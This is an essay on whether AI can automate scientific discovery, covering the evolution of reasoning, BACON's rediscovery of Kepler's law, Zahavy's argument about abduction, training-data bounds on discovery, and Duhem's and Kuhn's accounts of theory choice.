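In *The Unnatural Nature of Science*, the biologist Lewis Wolpert (2013) writes that an idea that fits common sense "will almost certainly be wrong" scientifically. He gives an example from mechanics, an experiment in which volunteers had to make a billiard ball travel along a curved path. Nearly all of them, including several physics graduates, moved their hand in a curve before letting go, and the ball rolled off in a straight line.

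McCauley adds that people are bad at the reasoning that science requires. One of his examples is the Wason selection task. In a common version, participants see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The correct choice is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would refute the rule. Many people choose A and 4 instead, although nothing behind the 4 could refute it. About 80% of participants get the task wrong.

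Training doesn't reliably prevent errors in reasoning. Two events cannot be more likely to both happen than one of them is to happen, but people often rate the combination as more likely. In experiments by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, more than 80% of respondents with advanced statistical training made this mistake. Scientists also tend to look for evidence that supports their own theories and overlook the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias.

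The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in 2011 that these failures make sense if reasoning evolved for argument, mainly to persuade others and to avoid being persuaded too easily. Confirmation bias helps people argue for their own position, but listeners have to be more demanding to avoid being misled. If this argumentative theory is right, people should reason better in a group whose members disagree than alone, and groups do solve the Wason task much more often than individuals. McCauley observes that throughout the history of science, researchers have also been far better at finding flaws in their rivals' theories than in their own.

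On this theory, the ability to criticise is old, but science also needs people who disagree and a way to settle their disputes. Machines may need these too. AI agents can easily criticise each other's work, but this will help less if they overlook the same things, as the twelve models that converged on similar hypotheses may have done.

### Why organised science came so late

If people have been able to reason scientifically for 100,000 years, why did they take so long to start doing science? Faucher and colleagues call this the "1492 problem", a name they take from the philosopher Ronald Giere, who noted that science as we know it did not exist in 1492. Wolpert thinks science began only once, in Greece in about 600 BC. McCauley would also count ancient Babylonian, Chinese, Egyptian and Mayan astronomy and medieval Arab and Chinese science, but these are still a small fraction of human societies,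 whereas every society has technology. In an earlier essay, *The Cognitive Foundations of Religion and Science*, McCauley says the rarity of science is probably the best evidence that it is unnatural.

Gopnik answers that adults lacked evidence. Telescopes, microscopes and better communication gave a few people with free time many new observations, and the childhood process started again. Faucher and colleagues object that China had sophisticated instruments, systematic records, good roads and many scholars with free time well before Europe's scientific revolution, yet modern science did not emerge there. They think people also had to learn new norms about how to form and test beliefs. The philosopher Michael Strevens, in *The Knowledge Machine*, likewise emphasises a strict process of testing theories against observation.

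Science's late start is weaker evidence than it seems. As Carruthers notes, human genes can hardly have changed in the relevant ways over the past 10,000 years, so both sides have to explain the rise of science by something other than a new kind of brain. Reading also came late, yet nearly every child can learn to read. McCauley himself stresses the role of writing, printing, universities and public criticism. The rarity of science shows that inborn ability was not enough to produce it, but that ability may still have been substantial.

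The two sides also rely on evidence about different parts of research. Tracking suggests that people have an old talent for generating hypotheses about familiar things. Wolpert's and McCauley's evidence is mostly about testing hypotheses and choosing between theories in subjects far from everyday experience.

Neither side has much evidence about choosing problems, because a hunter already knows what the problem is. A tracker does have to decide which hypothesis to follow first, which is research judgement on a small scale. But trackers usually find out within hours or days whether they chose correctly, while Warren and Marshall waited years.

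### What this means for machines

Coey starts from Liebenberg's side of this dispute. He thinks our ancestors' environment "plausibly" rewarded scientific reasoning, including "taste, judgment, and honed intuition about promising research directions". It also rewarded recognising faces, producing language and understanding what other people think, and AI has been steadily matching or surpassing people at these skills. He asks why science would be any different. He can imagine an AI that repeats Einstein's 1905 discoveries with a knowledge cutoff of 1904 but still can't sell business software as well as the best human salesperson.

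Moravec's reasoning leads from the same premise to the opposite conclusion. He believed that abstract thought was new and therefore easy for machines. If evolution has in fact refined scientific reasoning, his logic implies that people are very good at it and that machines will take a long time to catch up. Moravec and Coey part at a single step, which is whether selection for a skill makes it hard to automate:

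| | Selection makes a skill hard to automate | Selection makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| **Evolution refined scientific reasoning** | Research is automated late | No reason to expect research late (Coey) |
| **Evolution did not refine it** | Research is automated early (Erdil) | No reason to expect research early |

The dispute about trackers and children therefore matters only if Moravec is right about this step. Coey's examples count against Moravec, but they leave out walking and handling objects, which were Moravec's main cases. Narayanan's complaint about biased samples applies here too. Coey's comparison also depends on grouping science with language and face recognition, but McCauley puts science in a different group. In *Why Religion Is Natural and Science Is Not*, an essay for The Montreal Review, he describes reading emotions in faces and speaking as natural abilities that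 children acquire without instruction, and says that science takes decades of education.

The skills on Coey's list may have been automated because people had recorded them so thoroughly, in enormous numbers of photographs and texts that developers could use to train models. To extend his argument to research judgement, Coey must also assume that scientists have left a comparable record of it, or that some other kind of training can replace that record. Published papers mostly describe projects that worked, not the ones that researchers considered and rejected. Some expertise leaves no written record. Liebenberg writes that an invaluable store of knowledge was lost when the !Xõ master tracker !Nam!kabe Molote died in 1995.

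Someone who follows Moravec must assume the opposite, that data and training cannot make up for what evolution gave people in science, although they did for faces and language. Pointing to a shortage of data on research judgement is not enough, because that shortage would delay automation even if evolution had never favoured the skill.

On Gopnik's view, evolution could still help explain why scientific discovery might be harder to automate. If evolution gave people a general ability to learn from little evidence, as Sutskever also suspects, that ability would help them most where data is scarce. Machines could then match people at recognising faces, for which they have millions of examples, and still fall behind at choosing research problems. This argument would no longer apply if developers made models that learn as much from a few examples as people do.

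## Can forming hypotheses be reduced to a procedure?

A machine can form hypotheses only by following some procedure, however people came by the ability. For much of the twentieth century, most philosophers of science doubted that such a procedure existed. They separated the "context of discovery", in which somebody thinks of an idea, from the "context of justification", in which scientists test and defend it, and they thought only testing had a logic.

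Philosophers usually associate the terms "context of discovery" and "context of justification" with Hans Reichenbach, who wrote about them in 1938. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, Karl Popper had already written in 1934 that the act of conceiving a theory seemed to him "neither to call for logical analysis" nor to allow it. Carl Hempel later argued that no mechanical rule could extract a theory from data, because theories contain terms such as "atom" and "electron" that do not occur in the data they explain.

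Their view suggests, but doesn't strictly imply, that machines would test hypotheses well long before they could invent them. Popper left it to psychologists to explain how ideas occur to people. Reichenbach thought that scientists often reach their ideas by induction, although he regarded this as a fact about psychology. A procedure can also be useful without guaranteeing success. Chess programs, for example, play superbly using rules of thumb that aren't certain to find the best move.

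### Search guided by rules of thumb

Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of artificial intelligence, and his coauthors Langley and Bradshaw argue in *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving* (1981) that discovery consists of the same mental processes as ordinary problem solving. A problem solver starts from one state, applies operations that lead to other states, and stops at a state that meets the goal. In chess, the states are arrangements of the pieces. There are usually far too many states to try them all, so the solver needs heuristics, or rules of thumb about where to look next.

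Experts in a settled field have strong methods, tailored to problems they recognise. Scientists working on unfamiliar problems have no such methods and must use weak ones, which work in any field because they assume little about it. One weak method is to generate candidates and test each of them. Another is to modify the candidates that have done best so far. A third, means-ends analysis, is to compare a candidate with the goal and look for a change that would reduce the difference.

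Simon and his co-authors accept the odd implication that routine science resembles the work of an expert, while revolutionary science resembles the trial and error of a novice. On this view, a revolutionary discovery needs no special faculty. *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation* (Bradshaw, Langley and Simon, 1983) describes an earlier form of the hypothesis, in which creative thinking differs from other thinking only in how vague its problems are and how persistent the thinker is. Simon concluded in *The Scientist as Problem Solver* that we "can dispense with a theory of scientific discovery".

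### How BACON finds Kepler's third law

BACON, a program that Langley, Simon and Bradshaw developed from the late 1970s, puts this claim to the test. It receives a table of numbers and looks for a combination of them that stays constant. Its main rules are simple:

- If a quantity is constant, report it as a law.
- If two quantities rise together, compute their ratio.
- If one quantity rises while another falls, compute their product.
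- Treat each new ratio or product as a further column in the table.

Suppose the table lists three planets' distances from the sun (D) and the time each takes to orbit it (P), with Earth's values as the units. Mars, for example, has a D of 1.524 and a P of 1.881, consistent with the modern values in *Rediscovering Kepler's Third Law* (Wolfram, 2019).

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
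| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

1. D and P rise together, so the program computes their ratio, D/P. It falls from 1 to 0.439, so it isn't constant.
2. D rises while D/P falls, so the program multiplies them and gets D²/P. This rises from 1 to 2.282.
3. D²/P rises while D/P falls, so the program multiplies these two and gets D³/P², which is constant to within about 0.1%.

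BACON tolerates small errors, so it stops here and reports that the cube of the distance is proportional to the square of the period. This is Kepler's third law, published in 1619.

People seem to search for the law in much the same way. *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* reports an experiment in which 14 participants received equivalent numbers without being told what the numbers measured. Four found the law and a fifth came very close, using heuristics similar to BACON's.

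Kepler's law describes the orbits without explaining them. Newton's theory of gravity explains the law, partly by introducing a new property, mass. It also accounts for most of Jupiter's 0.1% deviation from the law, because in Newton's theory D³/P² depends on the combined mass of the sun and the planet, and Jupiter has about a thousandth of the sun's mass. BACON would ignore this deviation as noise.

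But the program can introduce some new terms, which weakens Hempel's objection. Around 1760 the Scottish chemist Joseph Black was trying to understand the temperatures that result from mixing hot and cold liquids. The data he used were 25 to 35 years old, and they had confused people because mercury affects the final temperature less than an equal volume of water does, although it is much heavier. Black solved the problem by giving each substance its own number, its specific heat. When BACON receives similar data and finds that changing the liquid changes the result, it attaches a new number to each liquid, and these numbers are the specific heats. A mechanical rule thus produces a term that does not occur in the data. "Atom" is a harder case because it names a new kind of object, not just a number that makes an equation work.

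### People had already set the problem

BACON's success depended on someone choosing to give it the planets' distances and periods and to leave out their colour, size and brightness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the program can't decide which data are relevant, which of them to relate or what form of law to look for. BACON also works alone. Downes (1990), in *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery*, points out that a related program, KEKADA, simulates a single mind discovering how the body makes urea, although the biochemist Hans Krebs made that discovery with an assistant who did much of the laboratory work.

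Battleday and Gershman generalize the complaint about the columns and base their distinction between the easy problem and the hard problem on this general version. Decades earlier, the cognitive scientists David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter had objected that the programmers chose their inputs with hindsight. Battleday and Gershman illustrate this objection with STAHLp, a program that rediscovers oxygen.

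Chemists of the 1770s thought that metals lose an inflammable substance, phlogiston, when heated. The program STAHLp starts with two beliefs from that period: that mercury consists of calx of mercury (a red powder) and phlogiston, and that the calx consists of mercury and a colourless gas. Together these imply that the calx contains itself. The program searches for the least disruptive change that removes this problem, and adds the gas, oxygen, to the first belief.

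Chemists in continental Europe could not have made this repair so easily, because they did not think that air could take part in chemical compounds. Antoine Lavoisier first had to reject that assumption. STAHLp also requires the two sides of a reaction to balance, but chemists rarely measured the surrounding air, so their equations seldom balanced. Lavoisier had to develop the method of weighing everything before and after a reaction. STAHLp therefore starts with the results of much of his hardest work.

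The same division of labour appears in modern successes. The original protein-folding problem was how a chain of amino acids moves into its final shape. AlphaFold's developers instead asked which shape the chain ends up in, because there was plenty of data for answering that question. The project was possible because people made this choice. Battleday and Gershman think setting a problem means deciding which phenomena a theory should explain and which constraints it must respect. Scientists often revisit both decisions after finding they have been solving the wrong problem.

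This is a strong objection to BACON as a complete model of discovery, but it doesn't show that setting a problem isn't a kind of search. Simon could reply that choosing the columns is another search, through a larger space. But that larger search has no clear stopping rule. BACON can stop when it finds a number that stays constant, whereas a scientist has no comparable test to show in advance that a pair of variables is worth a year's work, and so has to rely on research judgement.

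Language models are also less exposed to the objection than BACON was. Nobody gives them a fixed set of columns, and their training data mentions almost every variable scientists have ever measured. None of the three systems Battleday and Gershman examine in detail is a language model. The newer objection is that language models lack a form of reasoning needed to propose a really new explanation.

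### Deduction, induction and abduction

This objection relies on Peirce's division of reasoning into three kinds. They differ in which two of three statements a person starts from and which one they infer. The ulcer bacterium provides an example:

- **Rule:** the bacterium inflames the stomach of anyone it infects.
- **Case:** this patient has the infection.
- **Result:** this patient's stomach is inflamed.

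Deduction goes from a rule and a case to a result. If a doctor knows that a certain bacterium always inflames the stomach and that a patient is infected with it, the doctor can conclude that the patient's stomach is inflamed. Induction goes from cases and results to a rule, as when a doctor finds inflammation in one infected patient after another and concludes that the bacterium causes it. Abduction goes from a rule and a result to a case. A doctor who knows that the bacterium causes inflammation and sees that a patient's stomach is inflamed might infer that the patient may be infected. Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion if its premises are true. The abduction could easily be wrong, since alcohol and some painkillers also inflame the stomach.

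A doctor who makes this diagnosis picks an explanation from a known list, which philosophers call selective abduction. Warren had no such list in 1979, because medicine had no rule linking bacteria to stomach inflammation, so he had to propose a rule. This is creative abduction, which corresponds to hypothesis generation.

In the late 1950s the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson tried to show that creative abduction has a logic. In his scheme, a scientist meets a surprising fact, notices that it would be unsurprising if some type of hypothesis were true, and so has good reason to develop a hypothesis of that type. Critics replied that the scheme is too permissive, since many hypotheses would explain any given fact. It also leaves out the most important step, because the hypothesis already appears in the second step with no account of how anyone thought of it.

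### Zahavy's argument

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that language models can't take this step. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, takes his title from Einstein, who described discovery as a "jump" from experience to axioms, followed by deductions from those axioms. His example is general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time. The argument has four premises:

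1. Einstein did not reach the theory by induction, because Newton's theory already fitted almost all the data.
2. He did not reach it by deduction, because deduction starts from axioms and cannot supply them.
3. He reached it by abduction, which he performed by imagining physical experiences.
4. Language models can do induction and deduction, but they have no physical experience to draw on.

Zahavy concludes that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump, but he thinks a modern model could plausibly derive the rest of the theory if given the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915. He limits his argument to the physical sciences, so AI discoveries of new mathematical objects, such as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in 2026, don't directly contradict it. As a remedy, he proposes giving AI systems a simulated physical world in which they can act and see what happens.

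### Einstein's search from 1907 to 1915

Zahavy's history, which follows the historian of science John Norton, begins in 1907, when an editor asked Einstein to review his special theory of relativity. The theory applied only to observers moving at constant speed in a straight line. While writing the review, Einstein realized that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity, an idea he later called the happiest thought of his life. Conversely, a person in a closed box that accelerates through empty space would see objects fall to the floor as they do on Earth. Einstein inferred that gravity and acceleration are equivalent in their local effects. By 1912 he had used this equivalence principle to predict that gravity bends light and slows clocks.

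In the summer of 1912 Einstein realised that he needed the mathematics of curved spaces, and he turned to his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician. They listed conditions that the new theory of gravity had to satisfy. For example, the energy of a gravitational field must itself produce gravity, and the equations must reduce to Newton's when gravity is weak and nothing moves fast.

Grossmann found the right measure of curvature and derived from it a quantity nearly identical to the one in the final theory. But he and Einstein dropped it because they concluded that it failed the second of these conditions. Their assumption about what a weak, unchanging gravitational field looks like was wrong. In 1913 they published a different theory with ten complicated equations that had no clear geometric meaning.

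Einstein defended this theory for two years. By the summer of 1915 he knew that it gave the wrong orbit for Mercury and could not account for rotation. He then found a flaw in his proof that the theory's equations were the only possible ones, and he went back to the approach he had abandoned. While the mathematician David Hilbert worked on the same problem, Einstein submitted four papers in four weeks that November. The third correctly predicted Mercury's orbit, and the fourth, on 25 November, contained the final equations.

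### Whether Einstein had anything to learn from

Zahavy's first premise is mostly right about how the search began. Newton's theory says that all bodies fall with the same acceleration, and by Einstein's time experiments had confirmed this to about one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. A program that adjusted a theory only to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to correct.

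But a theory can have defects that don't cause prediction errors. In Newton's theory, one property of a body determines how strongly gravity pulls it and another determines how hard it is to accelerate. The two are always equal, and the theory doesn't explain why. Einstein wrote that his idea gave this "uncommonly peculiar experimental law" a deep physical meaning. A system that looked for unexplained coincidences as well as errors would have had a reason to start from the same equality.

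Contradictions between theories are another kind of signal. For example, Newtonian gravity acts at a distance, while electromagnetism works through fields that fill space. Zahavy accepts that an AI system could plausibly detect such conflicts by searching the scientific literature, but argues that finding a conflict is much easier than resolving it. That is true, but a system that found one would still have a place to begin.

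Data also mattered more towards the end of the search. In Zahavy's own account, a wrong prediction about Mercury counted against the 1913 theory, and a correct one supported its successor. The first premise therefore holds for the 1907 idea but not for the whole search.

Zahavy has a better argument against treating discovery as data compression, the search for the shortest description of the observations. General relativity is elegant, but the intermediate theories that led to it were more complicated. A system that always chose the simplest repair might have kept Newton's theory and posited another planet instead of giving up flat space. This counts against any search that requires an immediate improvement at every step, but many search methods don't require one. A chess program, for example, will give up a queen if it finds a win several moves later.

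### Where axioms come from

The second premise is true as a matter of logic, because no valid argument leads from consistent axioms to others that contradict them. But a statement that is an axiom in one version of a theory may be a conclusion in another. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises a public reply to Zahavy in which a critic named Zheng-Xin notes that the physicist Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a different route. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum theory, assumed that a particle with certain properties carries gravity, and got the equations largely by deduction. Einstein could not have done this in 1907, because the quantum theory Feynman used did not exist yet. The example shows that there was more than one way to reach the theory, but not that a machine could have found it earlier.

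A machine can also propose an axiom without deducing it, by generating candidates and testing them, as Simon suggested. Much of Einstein's work after 1912 looks like this kind of search, with the list of conditions serving as the test. Zahavy himself compares it to what AI systems do now and thinks they could have found Einstein's 1913 mistake by systematically dropping assumptions. If so, a machine might have saved Einstein two years, but the equivalence principle would still have been the hard part.

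### Whether physical simulation is necessary

The third premise is the most doubtful. Einstein did imagine falling people and accelerating boxes, but this shows only that physical imagination is one way to form a hypothesis. Balani and Panda offer Max Planck as a counterexample. In 1900 Planck was trying to explain how much light a hot object gives off at each frequency. Classical physics implied that the energy should grow without limit at high frequencies, which is absurd. Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with light only in packets, each with the energy

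E = hν

where ν is the frequency of the light and h is a constant. High-frequency packets are so large that the heat of the object can rarely supply one, so the energy no longer grows without limit. Planck reached this idea by counting the ways to divide a fixed amount of energy among many oscillators. He did not need to imagine how anything feels.

Balani and Panda's account of Planck's motive is less reliable. They write that the infinite prediction forced him to act and that he had no dataset to compress. Historians of physics generally think he was trying to justify a formula he had already fitted to new measurements, and the name "ultraviolet catastrophe" for the infinite prediction dates only from 1911. Balani and Panda themselves grant that the formula fitted the data before he introduced packets. Induction therefore played a larger part than they suggest. Their example still counts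 against Zahavy, because Planck did not use a physical simulation on either account.

*Abduction Without a Body?* (Farmer, 2026) describes a model making an "identity abduction", the inference that two structures from different fields are really the same. Farmer showed an image-reading model a figure about the lasting distortions that gravitational waves leave behind. The model proposed that the mathematics was equivalent to a method astronomers use to map invisible mass from the distorted shapes of galaxies, and then checked the equivalence. Farmer presents the episode as showing that this is possible, not that models can generally do it, but a single real case is enough to refute the claim that they never can.

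Someone who agrees with Zahavy could answer that the figure contained concepts people formed through physical experience. That is probably true, but language models learn from text full of such concepts. Farmer points out that if this indirect contact with the world is enough, the argument is no longer a reason to think models can't form hypotheses.

### Whether language models lack the missing step

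The fourth premise rests on a confusion between how developers train a model and what the model can do afterwards. Training adjusts a language model to predict text, which is a kind of induction, but it doesn't follow that everything the trained model does is induction. Natural selection produced people who can reason, including Einstein, although the process itself involves no reasoning.

Zahavy also describes the ARC visual puzzles, in which the solver must infer a hidden rule from two to five examples. He says these require an abductive leap, because there is too little data for induction and nobody states the rule. By his own standard, then, any model that solves some of them can already do some abduction. The part he thinks is missing must be the physical one, which returns the argument to the third premise.

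Balani and Panda reject that premise but still think language models lack something needed to generate new axioms. They propose that a system can generate one only if its errors use more energy as they grow, so that it eventually has to give up the rule responsible. A language model with fixed weights (the numbers set during its training) uses no more energy to compute a false answer than a true one.

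As evidence, they cite an experiment in which a model with 70 billion weights correctly answered every question about established results but only 17% of those that required reasoning about unfamiliar situations. The spread of the probabilities it gave to possible next words, which measures its uncertainty, was almost the same for both kinds of question. This shows that the model's uncertainty did not reflect its lower accuracy on unfamiliar situations. It doesn't show that the model could not form hypotheses, since people are often confidently wrong too.

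The proposal also uses "cost" inconsistently. In the formal part of the paper it means energy, but in the historical part it includes the damage that the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's unpopular views did to his career. Another problem is that developers can make errors matter without changing the hardware. Reinforcement learning penalises wrong answers during training, and an agent that runs an experiment can read that its prediction failed and try something else. Balani and Panda suggest tests of their theory, such as whether hardware that spends more energy on larger errors forms better hypotheses, but have not carried them out.

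None of this proves that a language model could have thought of the equivalence principle, but Zahavy's argument doesn't show that it's impossible. The most direct way to find out is an Einstein test, which gives a model only what people knew before the discovery.

### How much discovery the training data allows

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) use statistics to study how often a model will produce true statements missing from its training data. They start from a method for estimating how much a sample has missed.

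Suppose someone collects 1,000 documents that each state one fact, and 200 of these facts appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is that the chance of finding a new fact in the next document is about

200 / 1,000 = 20%

When many facts have been seen only once, many others probably haven't been seen yet. If every fact had appeared dozens of times, the collection would probably be nearly complete.

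In 2024 the computer scientists Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used this estimate to explain why language models make things up. A well-calibrated model produces each kind of statement about as often as that kind occurs in the world's documents, so about 20% of its statements should be absent from its training data. Kalai and Vempala assumed that false statements vastly outnumber true ones and that all statements absent from the training data are equally likely to be true. Under these assumptions, nearly all of the model's new statements will be false, which makes discovery practically impossible.

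Uzunoglu and colleagues change the last assumption. They suppose there is a frontier of plausible statements that existing knowledge supports but doesn't settle. Each statement on the frontier has a probability between α and β of being true, and almost all other unseen statements are false. If every statement on the frontier has a 50% chance of being true, the model will on average make one false statement there for each discovery. If the chance is 10%, it will make nine.

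Leaving out some small correction terms, the share of the model's statements that are discoveries then lies between a floor and a ceiling:

floor = α × (1 − ρ) × (m − c)

ceiling = β × (m + c)

Here m is the share of training documents whose fact appears only once, and c measures how badly calibrated the model is. ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that miss the frontier. With invented values of m = 0.20, c = 0.02, α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.4, the floor is about 1% and the ceiling is 11%. Nobody can yet calculate these limits for a real field of science, because α and β are very hard to estimate.

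The ceiling is also less strict than it sounds. It rises with c, so a badly calibrated model, such as one that guesses too freely, may make more discoveries than a careful one. It also applies to single statements, and a model can make as many attempts as someone is willing to check.

The theory predicts that a model will discover more if more of its training facts appear only once. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this on two open models, one from OpenAI and one from Google. In one task, the models received a set of chemical elements, some desired properties and a partial description of a crystal, and had to name the exact material. The researchers trained them on a database from November 2024 and tested them on materials that first appeared in its September 2025 version, after the models' knowledge cutoffs. They varied how many training examples had a combination of elements that appeared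 only once.

The OpenAI model found 21.3% of the new materials in 16 attempts each when no combination was unique, and 27.8% when every combination was unique. The discovery rate also rose in the second task, in which the models had to find a single change to a 200-letter stretch of DNA that would give it a specified activity in three types of cell.

A more varied training set might have produced the same effect, so the researchers built training sets that all had 10,000 examples and 5,000 combinations of elements, and changed only how many combinations appeared once. Discovery still increased. But when they trained the model on the same examples three or five times, its calibration worsened and the effect disappeared, as expected from the theory.

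However, the main result supports the theory only loosely, because the theorems apply to new facts from the same source as the training data, and the later materials differ considerably from the earlier ones. The theorems do apply to the held-out materials from the 2024 database, and there discoveries and false answers increased together, as predicted. The researchers also controlled only the final stages of training, not the enormous amount of text used in earlier training.

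Both tasks are easy problems in Battleday and Gershman's sense, because people specified the input, the form of the answer and the way to score it. The experiments therefore show that language models can produce correct hypotheses that nobody had given them, but only within a framework people had set up. A new framework would be at the far edge of the frontier, where existing knowledge gives each idea very little support. If one such idea in a thousand is true, a model would produce 999 false ones for each discovery. On this theory, a machine can produce revolutionary hypotheses, but finding them takes a lot of work, and how much depends on how well someone can tell the good ones from the bad. Even experts can misjudge this, as Einstein and Grossmann did when they discarded the nearly correct equations they had by 1913.

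## Can choosing between theories be reduced to a rule?

A simple rule for testing theories can reject a nearly correct one if a background assumption is wrong. The philosophers who denied that discovery has a logic thought that testing does have one, which suggests that recognising a good theory may be easier to automate than inventing one. Popper's basic idea seems simple enough to program: derive a prediction from a theory, compare it with observation, and reject the theory if the prediction fails. Einstein and Grossmann did roughly this, and rejected their nearly correct equations because of a mistaken background assumption.

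### What a failed prediction shows

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the general problem in the early twentieth century. A theory predicts very little by itself. To work out from Newton's law of gravity where a planet will be tonight, an astronomer also needs the masses and positions of other planets, a theory of how telescopes bend light, and the claim that nothing else is pulling on the planet. These background claims are auxiliary assumptions. If T is the theory, A₁ to Aₙ are the auxiliary assumptions and O is the predicted observation, a failed test has this form:

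1. If T and A₁ and … and Aₙ are all true, then O.
2. O is false.
3. Therefore at least one of T, A₁, …, Aₙ is false.

If a prediction derived from a theory and ten auxiliary assumptions fails, at least one of those 11 claims is false. There are 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 combinations of claims that could be false, and logic alone doesn't favour any of them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts Duhem's example from optics. Newton's followers thought that light consists of particles, and their theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. The wave theory implied the opposite. When Léon Foucault compared the speeds in 1850, he found that light was slower in water, and some physicists considered the matter settled. Duhem replied that the experiment counted only against a set of claims taken together, including assumptions about how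 water acts on the particles. He thought physicists could have built a particle theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had wanted to. After 1905 they did return to particles of light, though of a very different kind.

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument to all knowledge in 1951. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street but sees none could conclude that this is the wrong street, that they have forgotten what brick looks like, or even that they are hallucinating. Quine thought some of these responses were more sensible than others. He thought people prefer the smallest change to their least central beliefs, but he regarded this preference as a matter of psychology and convenience.

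Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, calls the thesis that evidence always leaves the choice of theory open "little more than speculation" and says it relies on an impoverished account of induction. He has a point, because two theories can both fit the evidence without being equally probable. But scientists still have to work out which is more probable, and this has sometimes taken decades.

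### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers could have blamed the law of gravity, and a few wondered whether it changes at great distances. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England instead gave up the assumption that there are only seven planets. Each calculated where an eighth would have to be, and in September 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of the position Le Verrier had predicted.

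Mercury's orbit also differed from what astronomers predicted. The point of the orbit closest to the sun moves slowly around the sun, and the pull of the known planets explains most of this movement but leaves 43 arcseconds per century unexplained. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, so the unexplained part would take about three million years to complete one turn.) *A special centennial* (Sheehan and Misch, 2016) describes how Le Verrier tried the assumption that had worked for Uranus and proposed that a planet or a ring of debris lay inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers called the planet Vulcan.

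Le Verrier calculated that a planet halfway between Mercury and the sun would need about Mercury's mass, according to PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't*. He thought people were unlikely to miss such a body during a total solar eclipse, so he suggested a group of small bodies instead. During the eclipse of 1878, two American astronomers, James Watson and Lewis Swift, reported seeing an unknown object. Universe Today's *A Weird West Tale and the Hunt for Vulcan* reports that their colleague Christian Peters doubted them and refused to go on "a wild goose chase after Le Verrier's mythical birds". Later searches found nothing, and in 1915 Einstein's general relativity accounted for the 43 arcseconds without a new planet.

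Duhem hoped that scientists' "good sense" would tell them when to abandon a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the two cases leave little of this hope, since the same strategy succeeded once and failed once. That is a little harsh, because it was sensible to look for a hidden planet both times, especially once Neptune had been found. It was harder to judge how many failed searches should have changed astronomers' minds.

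### Kuhn's five criteria

Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, lists five characteristics of a good theory:

- **Accuracy:** its consequences agree with existing observations.
- **Consistency:** it does not contradict itself or other accepted theories.
- **Scope:** it explains more than it was designed to explain.
- **Simplicity:** it brings order to facts that would otherwise seem unrelated.
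- **Fruitfulness:** it reveals new phenomena or new connections between known ones.

Kuhn thought that scientists share these criteria and are right to use them, but that the criteria don't amount to a rule. Each is imprecise, and they often conflict. Even accuracy alone can favor one theory on some facts and its rival on others. Lavoisier's oxygen theory explained the weights of substances before and after burning, which supporters of the phlogiston theory had hardly tried to do. But the phlogiston theory explained why metals are much more alike than their ores are, and the oxygen theory did not. Chemists had to decide which of these facts mattered more.

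The philosopher Samir Okasha has used a theorem from economics to argue that the problem is worse than Kuhn thought, as Marcoci and Nguyen (2019), in *Objectivity, Ambiguity, and Theory Choice*, explain. Suppose that three criteria rank theories X, Y and Z as follows:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | X | Y | Z |
| **Simplicity** | Y | Z | X |
| **Scope** | Z | X | Y |

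X ranks above Y on two of the three criteria, Y ranks above Z on two, and Z ranks above X on two, so a majority vote produces a cycle. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every way of combining such rankings has some defect of this general kind, unless it always follows the same criterion. His theorem assumes that the criteria only rank theories. A rule can escape it by also measuring how much better one theory is than another, but then someone has to decide how much accuracy is worth a given amount of simplicity.

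### Copernicus, Ptolemy and Brahe

The best-known conflict between the criteria began in 1543, when Copernicus published his theory that the earth circles the sun. Ptolemy's theory, in which everything circles the earth, was then about 1,400 years old. Kuhn says that Copernicus's theory was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Johannes Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Ptolemy's theory was clearly more consistent with the physics of the time, which explained falling stones and drifting clouds by assuming that the earth stands still at the centre.

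Whether Copernicus's system was simpler than Ptolemy's depended on what people counted. Predicting a planet's exact position took about the same amount of work in both. But to explain in outline why planets sometimes appear to move backwards against the stars, Copernicus needed only one circle per planet, whereas Ptolemy needed two.

Dwarkesh Patel, in an essay on what this history means for AI, says that Ptolemy's system was more accurate than Copernicus's because astronomers had spent millennia adding epicycles, small circles carried around on larger ones. Historians of astronomy generally regard this accumulation as a legend, and Kuhn claims only that Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's. Patel is right that Copernicus also used many epicycles. Copernicus rejected the off-centre point that Ptolemy had used to vary a planet's speed, and needed extra circles to replace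 it.

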